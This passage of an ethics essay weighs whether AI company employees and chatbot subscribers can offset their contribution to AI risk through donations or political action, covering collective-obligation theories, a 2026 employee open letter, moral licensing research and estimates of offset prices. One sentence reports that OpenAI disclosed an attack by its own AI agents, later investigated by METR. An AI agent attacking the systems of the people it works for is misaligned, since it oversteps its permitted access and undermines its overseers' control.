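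Nye and colleagues think philosophers have concentrated too much on whether people should bother to vote or change what they buy. They are more interested in where people should put their effort. In one of their examples, a good candidate for governor is far ahead and has plenty of volunteers, while several local races are close and short of help. The governor matters more than any local official, but another volunteer will do more good in a local race. The engineer might similarly choose a campaign with two staff members over a famous one.

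### Helping without making a difference

Many voters would be surprised to learn that they vote because of a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, and Julia Nefsky finds this implausible too. She thinks our main reason to contribute is to help bring about a good result, and that we can help without making a difference. In her view, an act can help as long as the result might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. So if a candidate has an even chance of winning, each supporter's vote has an even chance of helping to elect her.

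Nefsky thinks some contributions don't help. Nye and colleagues retell her case of three people who meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine. The machine sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One person has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill, and the third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter wouldn't buy another. The third person therefore has little or no reason to put it in, even if doing so might be fair or generous.

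This is a problem for anyone who thinks doing one's part is enough. Corvino and Pirni say that Jane, whose candidate lost, fulfilled her political responsibility. Nefsky could agree, because Jane's candidate might have won. But if Jane had campaigned where her candidate had no chance, her effort would have been like the quarter, and it is hard to see how it could have met a responsibility to change anything.

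Nye and colleagues argue that Nefsky's account still treats some useless acts as help. They imagine a worker who can help to organise a union on either the day shift or the night shift. On each shift, there is a 50 percent chance that three other people will come forward.

| | The other three come forward | The other three don't |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift, which needs 3 organisers | The union succeeds with or without the worker | The union fails with or without the worker |
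| Night shift, which needs 4 organisers | The union succeeds only if the worker joins | The union fails with or without the worker |

The worker should clearly choose the night shift. According to Nye and colleagues, Nefsky's account gives no reason to prefer it, because both efforts have an even chance of success and the worker would be one of four organisers in either. They conclude that our reasons to contribute must be proportional to both the chance of making a difference and the size of that difference.

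Part of this criticism rests on Nye and colleagues' reconstruction of Nefsky's view, since they admit that she doesn't explicitly endorse the measure of causal contribution they attribute to her. Their position is also compatible with much of what she wanted. People can vote to help, or because it is fair, as long as they choose between causes by expected benefit. Nye and colleagues also allow that we may judge who was responsible for a result by a different measure. For example, we might thank all four organisers on the day shift even though three would have been enough.

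A follower of Young can use this approach to explain why one person should campaign at all. But under this approach, money and time are both valued by what they achieve, so political action has no special standing. If the engineer's $40,000 would do more for an auditing law than her evenings of campaigning would, she has more reason to give the money.

### Obligations that millions of people share

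In *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations*, Anne Schwenkenbecher argues that the usual claim, that only collective action can remedy structural injustice, is too vague. She distinguishes two ways people can act together. In cooperative action, such as playing a duet, people have to respond to each other and know what the other intends. In distributive action, they make separate contributions to a shared goal, as neighbours do when they take turns clearing rubbish from a beach.

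Strangers on different continents can act distributively, without the close coordination a duet requires, if most of them know about a plan and most know that the others know about it. Schwenkenbecher's *Massively shared obligations* gives the example of TikTok users who booked tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa with no intention of going. Each needed only to know the plan and believe that others were following it.

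Schwenkenbecher includes donations to charities that seek lasting political and economic change among her examples of distributive action. On her account, someone who gives to such a charity is already acting with others, so Young's requirement doesn't exclude the gift. She thinks people can discharge some of their obligations through these donations, but she doesn't expect them to be enough. Addressing unjust trade agreements, for example, requires governments and other organised bodies to cooperate, and ordinary citizens can only support that work or make up for some of what those bodies fail to do.

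Schwenkenbecher also has an answer for people who say they make no difference. Suppose five bystanders see someone drowning, and the rescue takes two people. She starts from what the group can do. The five can save the swimmer, so each should ask what pattern of action would be best for the group and play a part in it. If only indispensable people had obligations, each bystander could walk away because the other four would be enough for the rescue.

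Nye and colleagues could reach almost the same conclusion by different reasoning. Suppose each of the other four bystanders has an even chance of stepping forward. You make the difference if exactly one of them does, which has a probability of 4 × (1/2)⁴, or one in four. A one in four chance of saving a life is a very strong reason to help. The two approaches differ mainly when enough other people are certain to act. In that case, Schwenkenbecher can still say that you share the obligation, but your help would be as useless as the quarter.

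She calls such obligations only "weakly" collective. They become stronger when people can talk to each other, agree on tasks and take over from those who drop out. The subscriber can't do this with millions of others, so money may be most of what he can contribute. The engineer could organise her colleagues. If she only donates, she leaves that work undone, and few outsiders could do it for her.

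### How much activism people owe

The subscriber might accept all this and still not want to spend his weekends at meetings. *Between Activism and Apathy* (Hobbs 2025) argues that we can expect only so much political participation from ordinary citizens. Philosophers have often pointed out that activism can demand too much. Hobbs adds that people have a legitimate claim to some time of their own, that we should respect different ways of living, and that society and politics need a division of labour. For example, a nurse who works nights and plays in an orchestra has not obviously failed anyone by not going to rallies.

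Hobbs doesn't think this releases the nurse from political responsibility. He proposes that people who are not activists can have "scaffolding responsibilities" to support the activism of others. He says in *Do global injustices such as climate change, sweatshop labour and global poverty* (University of Leeds) that political movements have relied on such support from the Civil Rights Movement to the present day. The nurse could look after an organiser's children during a march. It seems arbitrary to count this as scaffolding but not paying a babysitter to do it, so a donation to a campaign should count too.

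Whether money is a good substitute for time depends on whose time it is. The engineer earns $400,000 for about 2,000 hours of work a year, so her $40,000 is 200 hours' pay. A campaign that pays its organisers $25 an hour could buy 1,600 hours of work with it. Giving 200 hours of her own time would therefore achieve more than giving the money only if her time were more than eight times as useful as a professional organiser's. Her time is almost certainly not that useful for knocking on doors, but it may well be for persuading other engineers at her company to back a safety law, because they know her and an outside organiser might not be able to meet them.

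Hobbs's argument is also a weaker defence for her than for the nurse, because it is about ordinary citizens and she has more influence over AI than most of them. Some of what we might ask of her, such as raising an objection in a meeting she already has to attend, would take none of her free time. She can appeal to the division of labour, but the work inside the company would then probably fall to her.

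It can also be a problem if too many people give money instead of time. A movement with 10,000 donors and no volunteers can hire staff, but a legislator may wonder how many voters it represents. The option to pay also favours people with high salaries. The engineer could donate a tenth of her income instead of volunteering any of her evenings, while a cleaner at her company might have only his evenings to give. Hobbs's argument makes it reasonable for some people to support activists with money, but it doesn't show that everyone who can afford to may give money instead of time.

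### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand people in roughly the engineer's position took political action together. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

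An early version of the letter had 1,171 signatures, and by 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Amodei signed, as did four of Anthropic's other co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, so donations probably helped to pay for it.

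The signatories wanted tools that would make it possible to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thinks so many people could sign because supporting preparation did not require believing that the time to act had come or accepting any particular view of the danger.

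The signatories disagreed with each other. Leo Gao, who had proposed the pledge for safety staff, wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down a "deadly race". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped the rules would not become excessive.

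Anthropic and OpenAI responded favourably. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes Anthropic as "glad to see broad agreement" on the need for such tools. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, but it expressed its support cautiously, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when the article appeared.

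In September, the leaders of other large AI companies joined Amodei's call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Trump rejected that call, but the employees' request could still succeed, because a government could refuse to slow AI down and still pay for the tools, such as a way to check that a foreign company has stopped training a model.

It is hard to know how much of the change in company leaders' views came from the letter. A week before it came out, OpenAI disclosed the attack by its own agents that METR later investigated. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On the day the letter appeared, he said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace AI development.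 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already called for an international standards body, and Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed the idea. Amodei's essay isn't good evidence of the letter's influence, because he had signed the letter and may already have held the same views.

The letter probably did more to show employees what others in the industry thought. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. This is close to Schwenkenbecher's condition for acting together. Before July, an engineer at OpenAI might have guessed that many people at Google shared her worries. Afterwards, they could read each other's names. A company that would like to slow down but fears that its rivals would take advantage also has slightly more reason to trust them if it can see a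 public list of their worried employees. Organisers of a conditional pledge to stop work would also know whom to ask first.

No single ordinary signature did much of this, since a list of 1,172 names gets the same headlines as a list of 1,171. A senior person's name counts for more, which is why news reports mentioned OpenAI's chief scientist and not the hundreds of engineers below him. But signing takes only a few minutes, so even a tiny chance of making a difference could justify it. Young asks far more of a person than a signature, and someone who agrees with Zheng that people change structures through their everyday roles would also want to know how the signatories then acted in their jobs.

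### Whether giving makes people do less

The engineer might give $40,000 to AI safety and then feel that she has done enough. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the tendency to behave less well after doing something good. Illingworth argues in *Giving Now* (2022) that donors are particularly prone to it. She suggests that members of the Sackler family, whose company sold the opioid OxyContin, may have felt that their generosity entitled them to put other people's lives at risk. She admits that this is speculative and that licensing among philanthropists is hard to prove without empirical studies.

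Peter Singer has proposed that the Sacklers give enough to reduce about as much suffering as they caused. Illingworth objects that they might then feel entitled to do as much harm again. She thinks donors should regard giving as a duty, because people who only pay what they owe earn no credit to use later. If Illingworth is right, the engineer would do better to think of her donation as compensation than as an offset, because an offset is meant to earn credit against a harm.

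The most relevant experiments concern support for climate policy. In 2017, Seth Werfel reported survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where many households had saved energy after the shutdown of the Fukushima nuclear plant. He asked a randomly chosen group to report the energy-saving steps they had taken. They were then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had taken more steps. Werfel argued that thinking about their own efforts made people believe the country was already making enough progress.

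David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments in 2019 on a different way of displacing support. Participants were less willing to support a carbon tax when they also had the option of enrolling households in a green energy plan automatically, while letting them opt out. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the automatic plan would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

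Neither set of experiments tested donations. Werfel's participants had saved energy, while those in the other experiments had only considered a policy. Both relied on survey answers, which may not match how people vote or whether they join a campaign months later. But the explanations easily apply to offsets. A donor who thinks she has cancelled her share of a problem may see less need for a law, and an organisation that sells offsets has little incentive to tell her how small her share was.

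Evidence for moral licensing in general is weaker than it once seemed. In a well-known early experiment, students who wrote about themselves in flattering words later gave less to charity than students who used unflattering ones. Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg tried three times to replicate that line of research and found no clear effect. In 2015, they combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had just done something good would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

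Even that is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott re-examined the evidence with two methods of correcting for this bias. One reduced the effect to about 0.18 standard deviations, and the other to roughly zero. The climate experiments may also capture more than licensing, since people can lose interest in a tax because they think the problem is smaller, without feeling entitled to do less. So a small licensing effect doesn't rule out some loss of political support.

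Suppose 200 of 1,000 donors would have campaigned for an AI law if they had never given, and giving reduces that number to 190. Losing those ten campaigners barely affects the structural argument, which applies equally to the 800 who would never have campaigned. If giving had no effect on campaigning, or even encouraged it, critics could no longer say that offsets weaken political movements, but they could still say that donors have more to do than give.

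Displacement would matter more to someone who defends offsets by adding up harms. Suppose the engineer's donation removes the 10 units of expected harm that her work adds, but giving leads her to drop a campaign that would have removed 3. Her donation then reduces expected harm by only 7 units compared with a year in which she did the same work and campaigned but didn't donate, so it doesn't fully offset the harm her work adds.

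Political action might have the same side effect as donating. An engineer who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could feel freer to spend the next year making AI models more powerful, and that would be as concerning as the same effect in a donor.

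## Can an AI offset be priced?

A donor who wants to cancel the harm she adds has to know how much to give. A few people have tried to estimate the amount for chatbot subscriptions and, more roughly, for salaries.

In March 2023, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, announced in *donation offsets for chatgpt plus subscriptions* that he would offset the $480 he expected to spend on ChatGPT over two years. He planned to give $240 each to GovAI, which studies how to regulate AI, and MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about the danger. When someone asked why he had matched his spending dollar for dollar, he said he had no principled reason and called the ratio a Schelling point, an option that people tend to settle on because it stands out. He doubted that estimates of the harm would help much in setting the amount.

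The exact amount matters a great deal for cancelling a harm, but little for one of Ladish's purposes, which was to show others that he cared about a shared problem and so encourage them to act too. People who replied to his post disagreed about the amount. TheoC, a commenter, thought a dollar of donations was nowhere near enough to make up for a dollar of revenue, because AI safety lacked ideas and talented people more than it lacked money. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the harm was negligible. He argued that Ladish's job did far more to reduce the risk than one subscription among millions did to increase it, and that this would be true however bad a catastrophe would be, since a worse catastrophe makes both effects bigger.

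### A model of the subscription

Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, estimated the amount for people who pay for a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind a chatbot. He assumes that investors value an AI company more highly when its revenue rises. The company can then raise more capital, which it spends on building more powerful AI. His calculation, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes to this:

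donation = spending × valuation per dollar of revenue × share of valuation raised as capital × cost of offsetting all AI company harm ÷ total AI company spending

The first three terms give the extra money the company spends because of the subscription. Dividing by total spending turns this into a share of everything AI companies do, and the remaining term converts that share into a donation.

Investors valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue in September 2025, while a typical startup that year was valued at about 7 times revenue. Dickens uses 7 as his middle estimate because hopes for future products may explain the rest of Anthropic's multiple. He expects companies to raise between 5 and 20 percent of their valuation. He also guesses that AI safety groups spend $30 million to $100 million a year and that offsetting all the harm would take 10 to 100 times as much, or $300 million to $10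 billion.

He estimates total spending from the money that three companies raised in 2025: $13 billion at Anthropic, $40 billion at OpenAI and perhaps $10 billion at xAI. He assumes that these companies account for half of the industry's spending and that the money will last 18 months, and arrives at $66 billion for 2026. His assumptions give $84 billion. Correcting this would lower every result by about a fifth, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

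| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation per dollar of revenue | $7 | $7 | $36 |
| Share of valuation raised as capital | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Extra company spending per subscription dollar | $0.35 | $0.70 | $7.20 |
| Cost of offsetting all AI company harm | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Total AI company spending | $66 billion | $66 billion | $66 billion |
| Donation per subscription dollar | $0.0016 | $0.03 | $1.09 |
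| Donation for a $240 subscription | $0.38 | $7.64 | $262 |

The formula includes the capital that investors add but leaves out the subscriber's own dollar. If the company spends that dollar on new models too, the extra spending in the middle column rises from $0.70 to $1.70, and the donation rises to nearly 8 cents. The true increase is smaller, because part of the dollar pays for running the chatbot for him.

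### Six cents or 87 cents

Dickens used Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertain inputs, so he got a range of possible answers with a probability for each. The median is $0.06 per subscription dollar and the mean is $0.87. The subscriber would give about $14 a year based on the median, or about $209 based on the mean.

The mean is higher than the median because a few very large results pull it up. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that 6 cents would be enough and a one in ten chance that it would take $8.16. The median is then 6 cents and the mean is 87 cents. Dickens's model must include some results well above the $1.09 in the high column. Half of its results are 6 cents or less, so even if all the others were $1.09, the mean would be only about 58 cents. Multiplying several uncertain numbers often produces a lopsided curve called a lognormal distribution. If his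 results follow one, there is about a one in eight chance that the true cost is above 87 cents, and about a one in twenty chance that it is above $2.70.

Dickens treats the mean as the expected cost, which suggests that the subscriber should pay 87 cents. This is right if he doesn't know how much harm a subscription does, because the small chance of a very large harm raises the expected harm, and cancelling it takes 87 cents. But suppose he knows the harm and doesn't know how much a donation achieves. There is a nine in ten chance that cancelling the harm would take 6 cents and a one in ten chance that it would take $8.16. A gift of 7 cents would then cancel slightly more than the whole harm in the likely case and almost none of it in the unlikely one, so on average it would remove as much harm as the subscription adds.

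Dickens's inputs include both kinds of uncertainty, so a subscriber who wants zero expected net harm probably needs to give an amount between the two figures. One who wants to be nearly certain of cancelling the harm has to give much more than either. Dickens decided to give an extra $240 a year, a dollar for each dollar he spends on Anthropic's chatbot Claude, because his model was too imprecise to justify a more exact amount.

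### The cost of cancelling all the harm

The $66 billion was a forecast, and a much larger figure is possible. In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported the planned investment of those four companies alone. Not all of that money is for AI, and adding AI companies' own spending to it would count some money twice, because they rent some of the data centres it pays for. Replacing $66 billion with $725 billion lowers the donation in the middle column from 3 cents to about 0.3 cents, and in the high column from $1.09 to about 10 cents.

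In this calculation, offsetting a subscription gets cheaper as AI companies spend more, partly because $240 is a smaller share of a larger total and partly because offsetting all the harm is assumed to still cost $3 billion or $10 billion. But an industry that spends 11 times as much probably does more harm. If the cost of a full offset rises in proportion, to $33 billion in the middle column, the subscriber's offset costs 3 cents again. The cost of a full offset could rise faster than that if AI advances so quickly that safety researchers have less time to study each new model.

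Dickens says he has "no clue" what a full offset would cost. He thinks that spending 100 times as much on technical research alone would probably not be enough, and that some of the money would have to go to policy work or to persuading companies to spend more on safety. To do the calculation, he has to assume that money alone can make AI safe, which he calls clearly false.

A comparison with malaria charities shows that his range may be optimistic. Suppose AI companies create a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, or 800 million expected deaths. If $10 billion could cancel this risk, donors to AI safety would prevent one expected death for every $12.50 they gave. By Stefánsson's figures, a malaria charity needs $3,000 to $5,000 to prevent one. If AI safety groups were only as cost-effective as the malaria charity, a full offset would cost between $2.4 trillion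 and $4 trillion. With the other values in the middle column, the subscriber would then have to give at least $25 for every dollar he spends on the chatbot.

One commenter on a post by Jacob Watts on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a much lower price. The commenter thought that giving $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety work among other things, would more than offset a $20-a-month subscription. When asked to defend this 1-to-24 ratio, the commenter admitted to not having thought about it, but suggested that equal percentage increases in safety and capabilities spending cancel out.

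Suppose AI safety groups spend $66 million a year and AI companies spend $66 billion. Under this rule, $240 of extra company spending requires a donation of 24 cents, so $10 is about 40 times what the subscriber needs to give. The rule assumes that doubling the AI safety budget would cancel all the harm. Dickens thinks it would take at least 10 times the current budget, but neither figure comes with evidence.

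All these figures depend on the assumption that paying an AI company does harm. A reader of *donation offsets for chatgpt plus subscriptions* on LessWrong suggested that OpenAI might be less reckless with a steady income from customers than if it relied on venture capital. Dickens acknowledges that giving money to Anthropic could be good if it is the least dangerous AI company, though he suspects that speeding it up is harmful too. If a subscriber thinks there is a 60 percent chance that his money does harm and a 40 percent chance that it does an equal amount of good, the expected net harm is a fifth of what it would be if he were sure it did harm.

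Watts wanted to avoid the problem by paying a subscription to an independent safety organisation that ran a freely available AI model. His money would pay for safety work instead of a frontier company's next model. The commenter who had proposed $10 a year suggested instead that AI companies offer a checkbox that would direct all of a customer's subscription revenue to safety research. This would be easier for customers, but a company could cut its existing safety budget by the same amount, leaving its total safety spending unchanged.

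### Carbon and AI compared

Carbon offsets often fall short, but the seller can at least state how many tonnes of carbon dioxide each one is supposed to remove. Someone offsetting a contribution to AI development has to meet the same conditions without a comparable figure.

| Condition | Carbon | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure |
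| Shared pool | One atmosphere | One risk to everybody in the case of a catastrophe, but different victims in the case of fraud or lost jobs |
| Additionality | Some households would have bought the stoves anyway | Another donor might have funded the same research |
| No displacement | Loggers may move to another forest | A company that slows down may lose customers to a less careful rival |
| Permanence | Trees rot and release their carbon | A safety method may not work on later models |
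| Timing | Trees take decades to absorb what a plane emits in hours | Researchers may finish after a company has released the dangerous model |

An AI offset does best on the shared pool, at least for someone who mainly fears a catastrophe. Its additionality depends on the organisation. Ladish had heard from staff that MIRI could use more money but was not badly short of it, and he supposed that GovAI was similar. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI replied that a lack of money would probably prevent hires and improvements it wanted to make over the next couple of years. A gift to GovAI in 2023 was therefore more likely to pay for work that would not otherwise have happened, though its situation may have changed since.

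Measurement is a more serious problem. With carbon, an inspector can visit a village, count the new stoves and estimate how much fuel they save. If an AI safety group receives $40,000, an inspector can find out whether it hired a researcher and whether she published anything, but not how much her paper lowered the risk of a catastrophe. Waiting doesn't help much either, because if no catastrophe happens, it will still be unclear whether her research prevented one.

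Buying extra to be safe also helps less than it does with carbon, because doubling a figure that may be wrong by a factor of several hundred provides little reassurance.

### A share of the engineer's salary

In the 2026 LessWrong discussion of Leo Gao's pledge for safety staff, a commenter suggested a different pledge in which employees of AI companies would donate to AI safety to offset some of the harm from capabilities work, much as people pledge a fixed part of their income to charity. The commenter asked what share of salary would bring a person's net harm to zero, listing 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 percent as possibilities.

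Another commenter guessed around 100 percent of salary on average, with large differences between people. This commenter thought a unit of safety is probably about 20 times as good as a unit of capabilities is bad, but that safety is hard to buy with money. If the engineer could buy safety as easily as her company buys capabilities, she would need to give only 5 percent of her salary, or $20,000. The 100 percent guess implies that her money buys only a twentieth as much safety as that, so she would need to give $400,000, which is more than she has after tax.

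If this guess is right, the engineer's $40,000 in donations offsets only a tenth of her harm. By Askell's standard it offsets even less, because she would have given $15,000 of it in the other job anyway. Ordinary employees could not afford to offset their work from their pay, so the guess is a stronger reason to leave the job than to donate.

The engineer would owe much less under Dickens's figures. Suppose her work does as much harm as any other $400,000 that AI companies spend. If a full offset costs $300 million, her share is about $1,800. At $3 billion it is about $18,000, and at $10 billion about $61,000. Her donation would cover her share in the first two cases. However, her salary may be a poor measure of what she adds. The company presumably hired her because it expected her work to be worth more than her pay. But it would have hired someone else if she had refused, so she may be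 adding very little.

The commenter who proposed the offsets also estimated that the world spends about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety. Dickens's figures imply a similar ratio, between 660 and 2,200 to 1, although both estimates may be based on the same rough impressions. The commenter thought that if every employee gave 10 percent, the ratio could eventually fall to 10 to 1.

Employees donating a tenth of their salaries to safety would bring the ratio of capabilities to safety spending down to 10 to 1 only if AI companies spent almost all their money on salaries. For every $1,000 of capabilities spending, there is now $1 for safety, and a ratio of 10 to 1 requires $100. AI companies also pay for chips, electricity and data centres, and employees can't donate a tenth of that money.

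| Salaries as a share of capabilities spending | Donations at 10 percent, per $1,000 of capabilities spending | Capabilities spending compared with safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | $50 | 20 to 1 |
| 20% | $20 | 48 to 1 |
| 10% | $10 | 91 to 1 |

Employees would have to give about half their pay to reach 10:1 if salaries make up a fifth of capabilities spending, and nearly all of it if salaries make up a tenth. These figures also assume that every employee takes part. When salaries are a tenth of spending and only one employee in ten makes the promise, the ratio falls from 1,000:1 to about 500:1.

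Even if salaries are only a tenth of spending, a universal 10 percent pledge would give AI safety 11 times as much money as it has now. That is near the bottom of the range of 10 to 100 times that Dickens thinks might offset all the harm. The pledge would also test TheoC's claim that the field lacks people more than money, because safety groups would have to find good uses for 11 times their current budget. Some of the donors would probably be among the best candidates for the jobs this money created.

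### Objections to salary offsets

The proposal was unpopular on LessWrong. One commenter pointed out that a promise to support "safety causes" hardly limits how the money is used, since some of those causes might speed up AI. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes a similar complaint about safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that methods for inspecting a model or making it follow instructions can help a company turn it into a product, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. It also argues that safety researchers cannot keep up with engineers who are making AI systems larger and connecting them to more of the outside world.

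These dangers are greatest inside the companies, but outside researchers publish their results too. If a grant removes 10 units of expected harm but adds 4 by speeding up development, the engineer has to give two-thirds more than she thought. If it adds 12, giving more increases the harm. She could reduce this danger by funding work that companies can't easily turn into a product, such as drafting an auditing law. Another participant in the discussion thought that people who refuse to contribute to capabilities at all will have little influence on safety, because researchers have to learn to control AI by working on real systems. That may justify some research with mixed effects, but it also makes the offset harder to calculate.

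Another commenter said that a safety researcher at an AI company who donates to AI safety is "doubling down" on her own harm. Suppose she took the job because she believes careful people should build powerful AI before careless people do, and gives her money to groups that share this belief. If she is wrong, her work makes the race worse and her donations encourage others to join it. The commenter suggested donating to causes that guard against the harm a donor may be doing. She could give to a campaign for an international pause, which would do the most good in the situation where her work does the most harm.

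Following this advice resembles buying insurance, but if she is right about the race, a successful campaign could leave the lead to people she trusts less. She would also have to fund people she disagrees with, which few donors want to do. The objection applies less to an engineer who took a capabilities job for the salary and already thinks AI is advancing too fast. That engineer's donation rests on a different belief from the one that would justify her work.

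Donating also gives the engineer a reason to keep earning. She could partly address this by writing down in advance what would make her resign and asking a friend outside the company to hold her to it. Her donations would still do some good in the meantime. But if she came to believe that her gifts were saving the world, she would be tempted to change her conditions for resigning once they were met.

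One commenter asked what purpose a pledge serves. It might stop people from gradually accepting behaviour they once thought wrong, show others that they can trust the person making it, or help her resist pressure at work. The commenter thought a promise to donate would do none of these, and that someone who only wants to do good can donate without promising to. Ladish's reason for announcing his offset is a partial answer. If the engineer tells her colleagues that she gives away $40,000 because she thinks their work is dangerous, they will probably believe she means it. But they will also see that she keeps the other $360,000 before tax, which is more than twice what she would earn elsewhere.

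Other commenters doubted that every harm has a price. One wrote that "there is no offsetting creating a world ender", and that some offsets would cost far more than people who believe in offsetting would ever pay. Nobody could make up for a catastrophe after it had happened, but the engineer is trying to offset a small increase in the risk of one, and people routinely put prices on small risks. To estimate the price, suppose again that AI companies create a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that her share of this risk equals her salary's share of their $66 billion. She would then add about 4,800 expected deaths a year. If AI safety groups prevented deaths only as cheaply as the malaria charity does, she would have to give between $15 million and $24 million every year.

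Another commenter called economic reasoning a way of subverting moral obligations, and asked what would happen if courts let people offset a murder. The commenter who had proposed the offsets replied that very few people think capabilities work is as bad as murder, and compared it with noise, pollution and gambling, for which governments charge taxes or sell licences. But in those cases a public authority sets the price, receives the money and can refuse the licence. The engineer would choose the price and the recipient herself, and the people she puts at risk would have no say in either.
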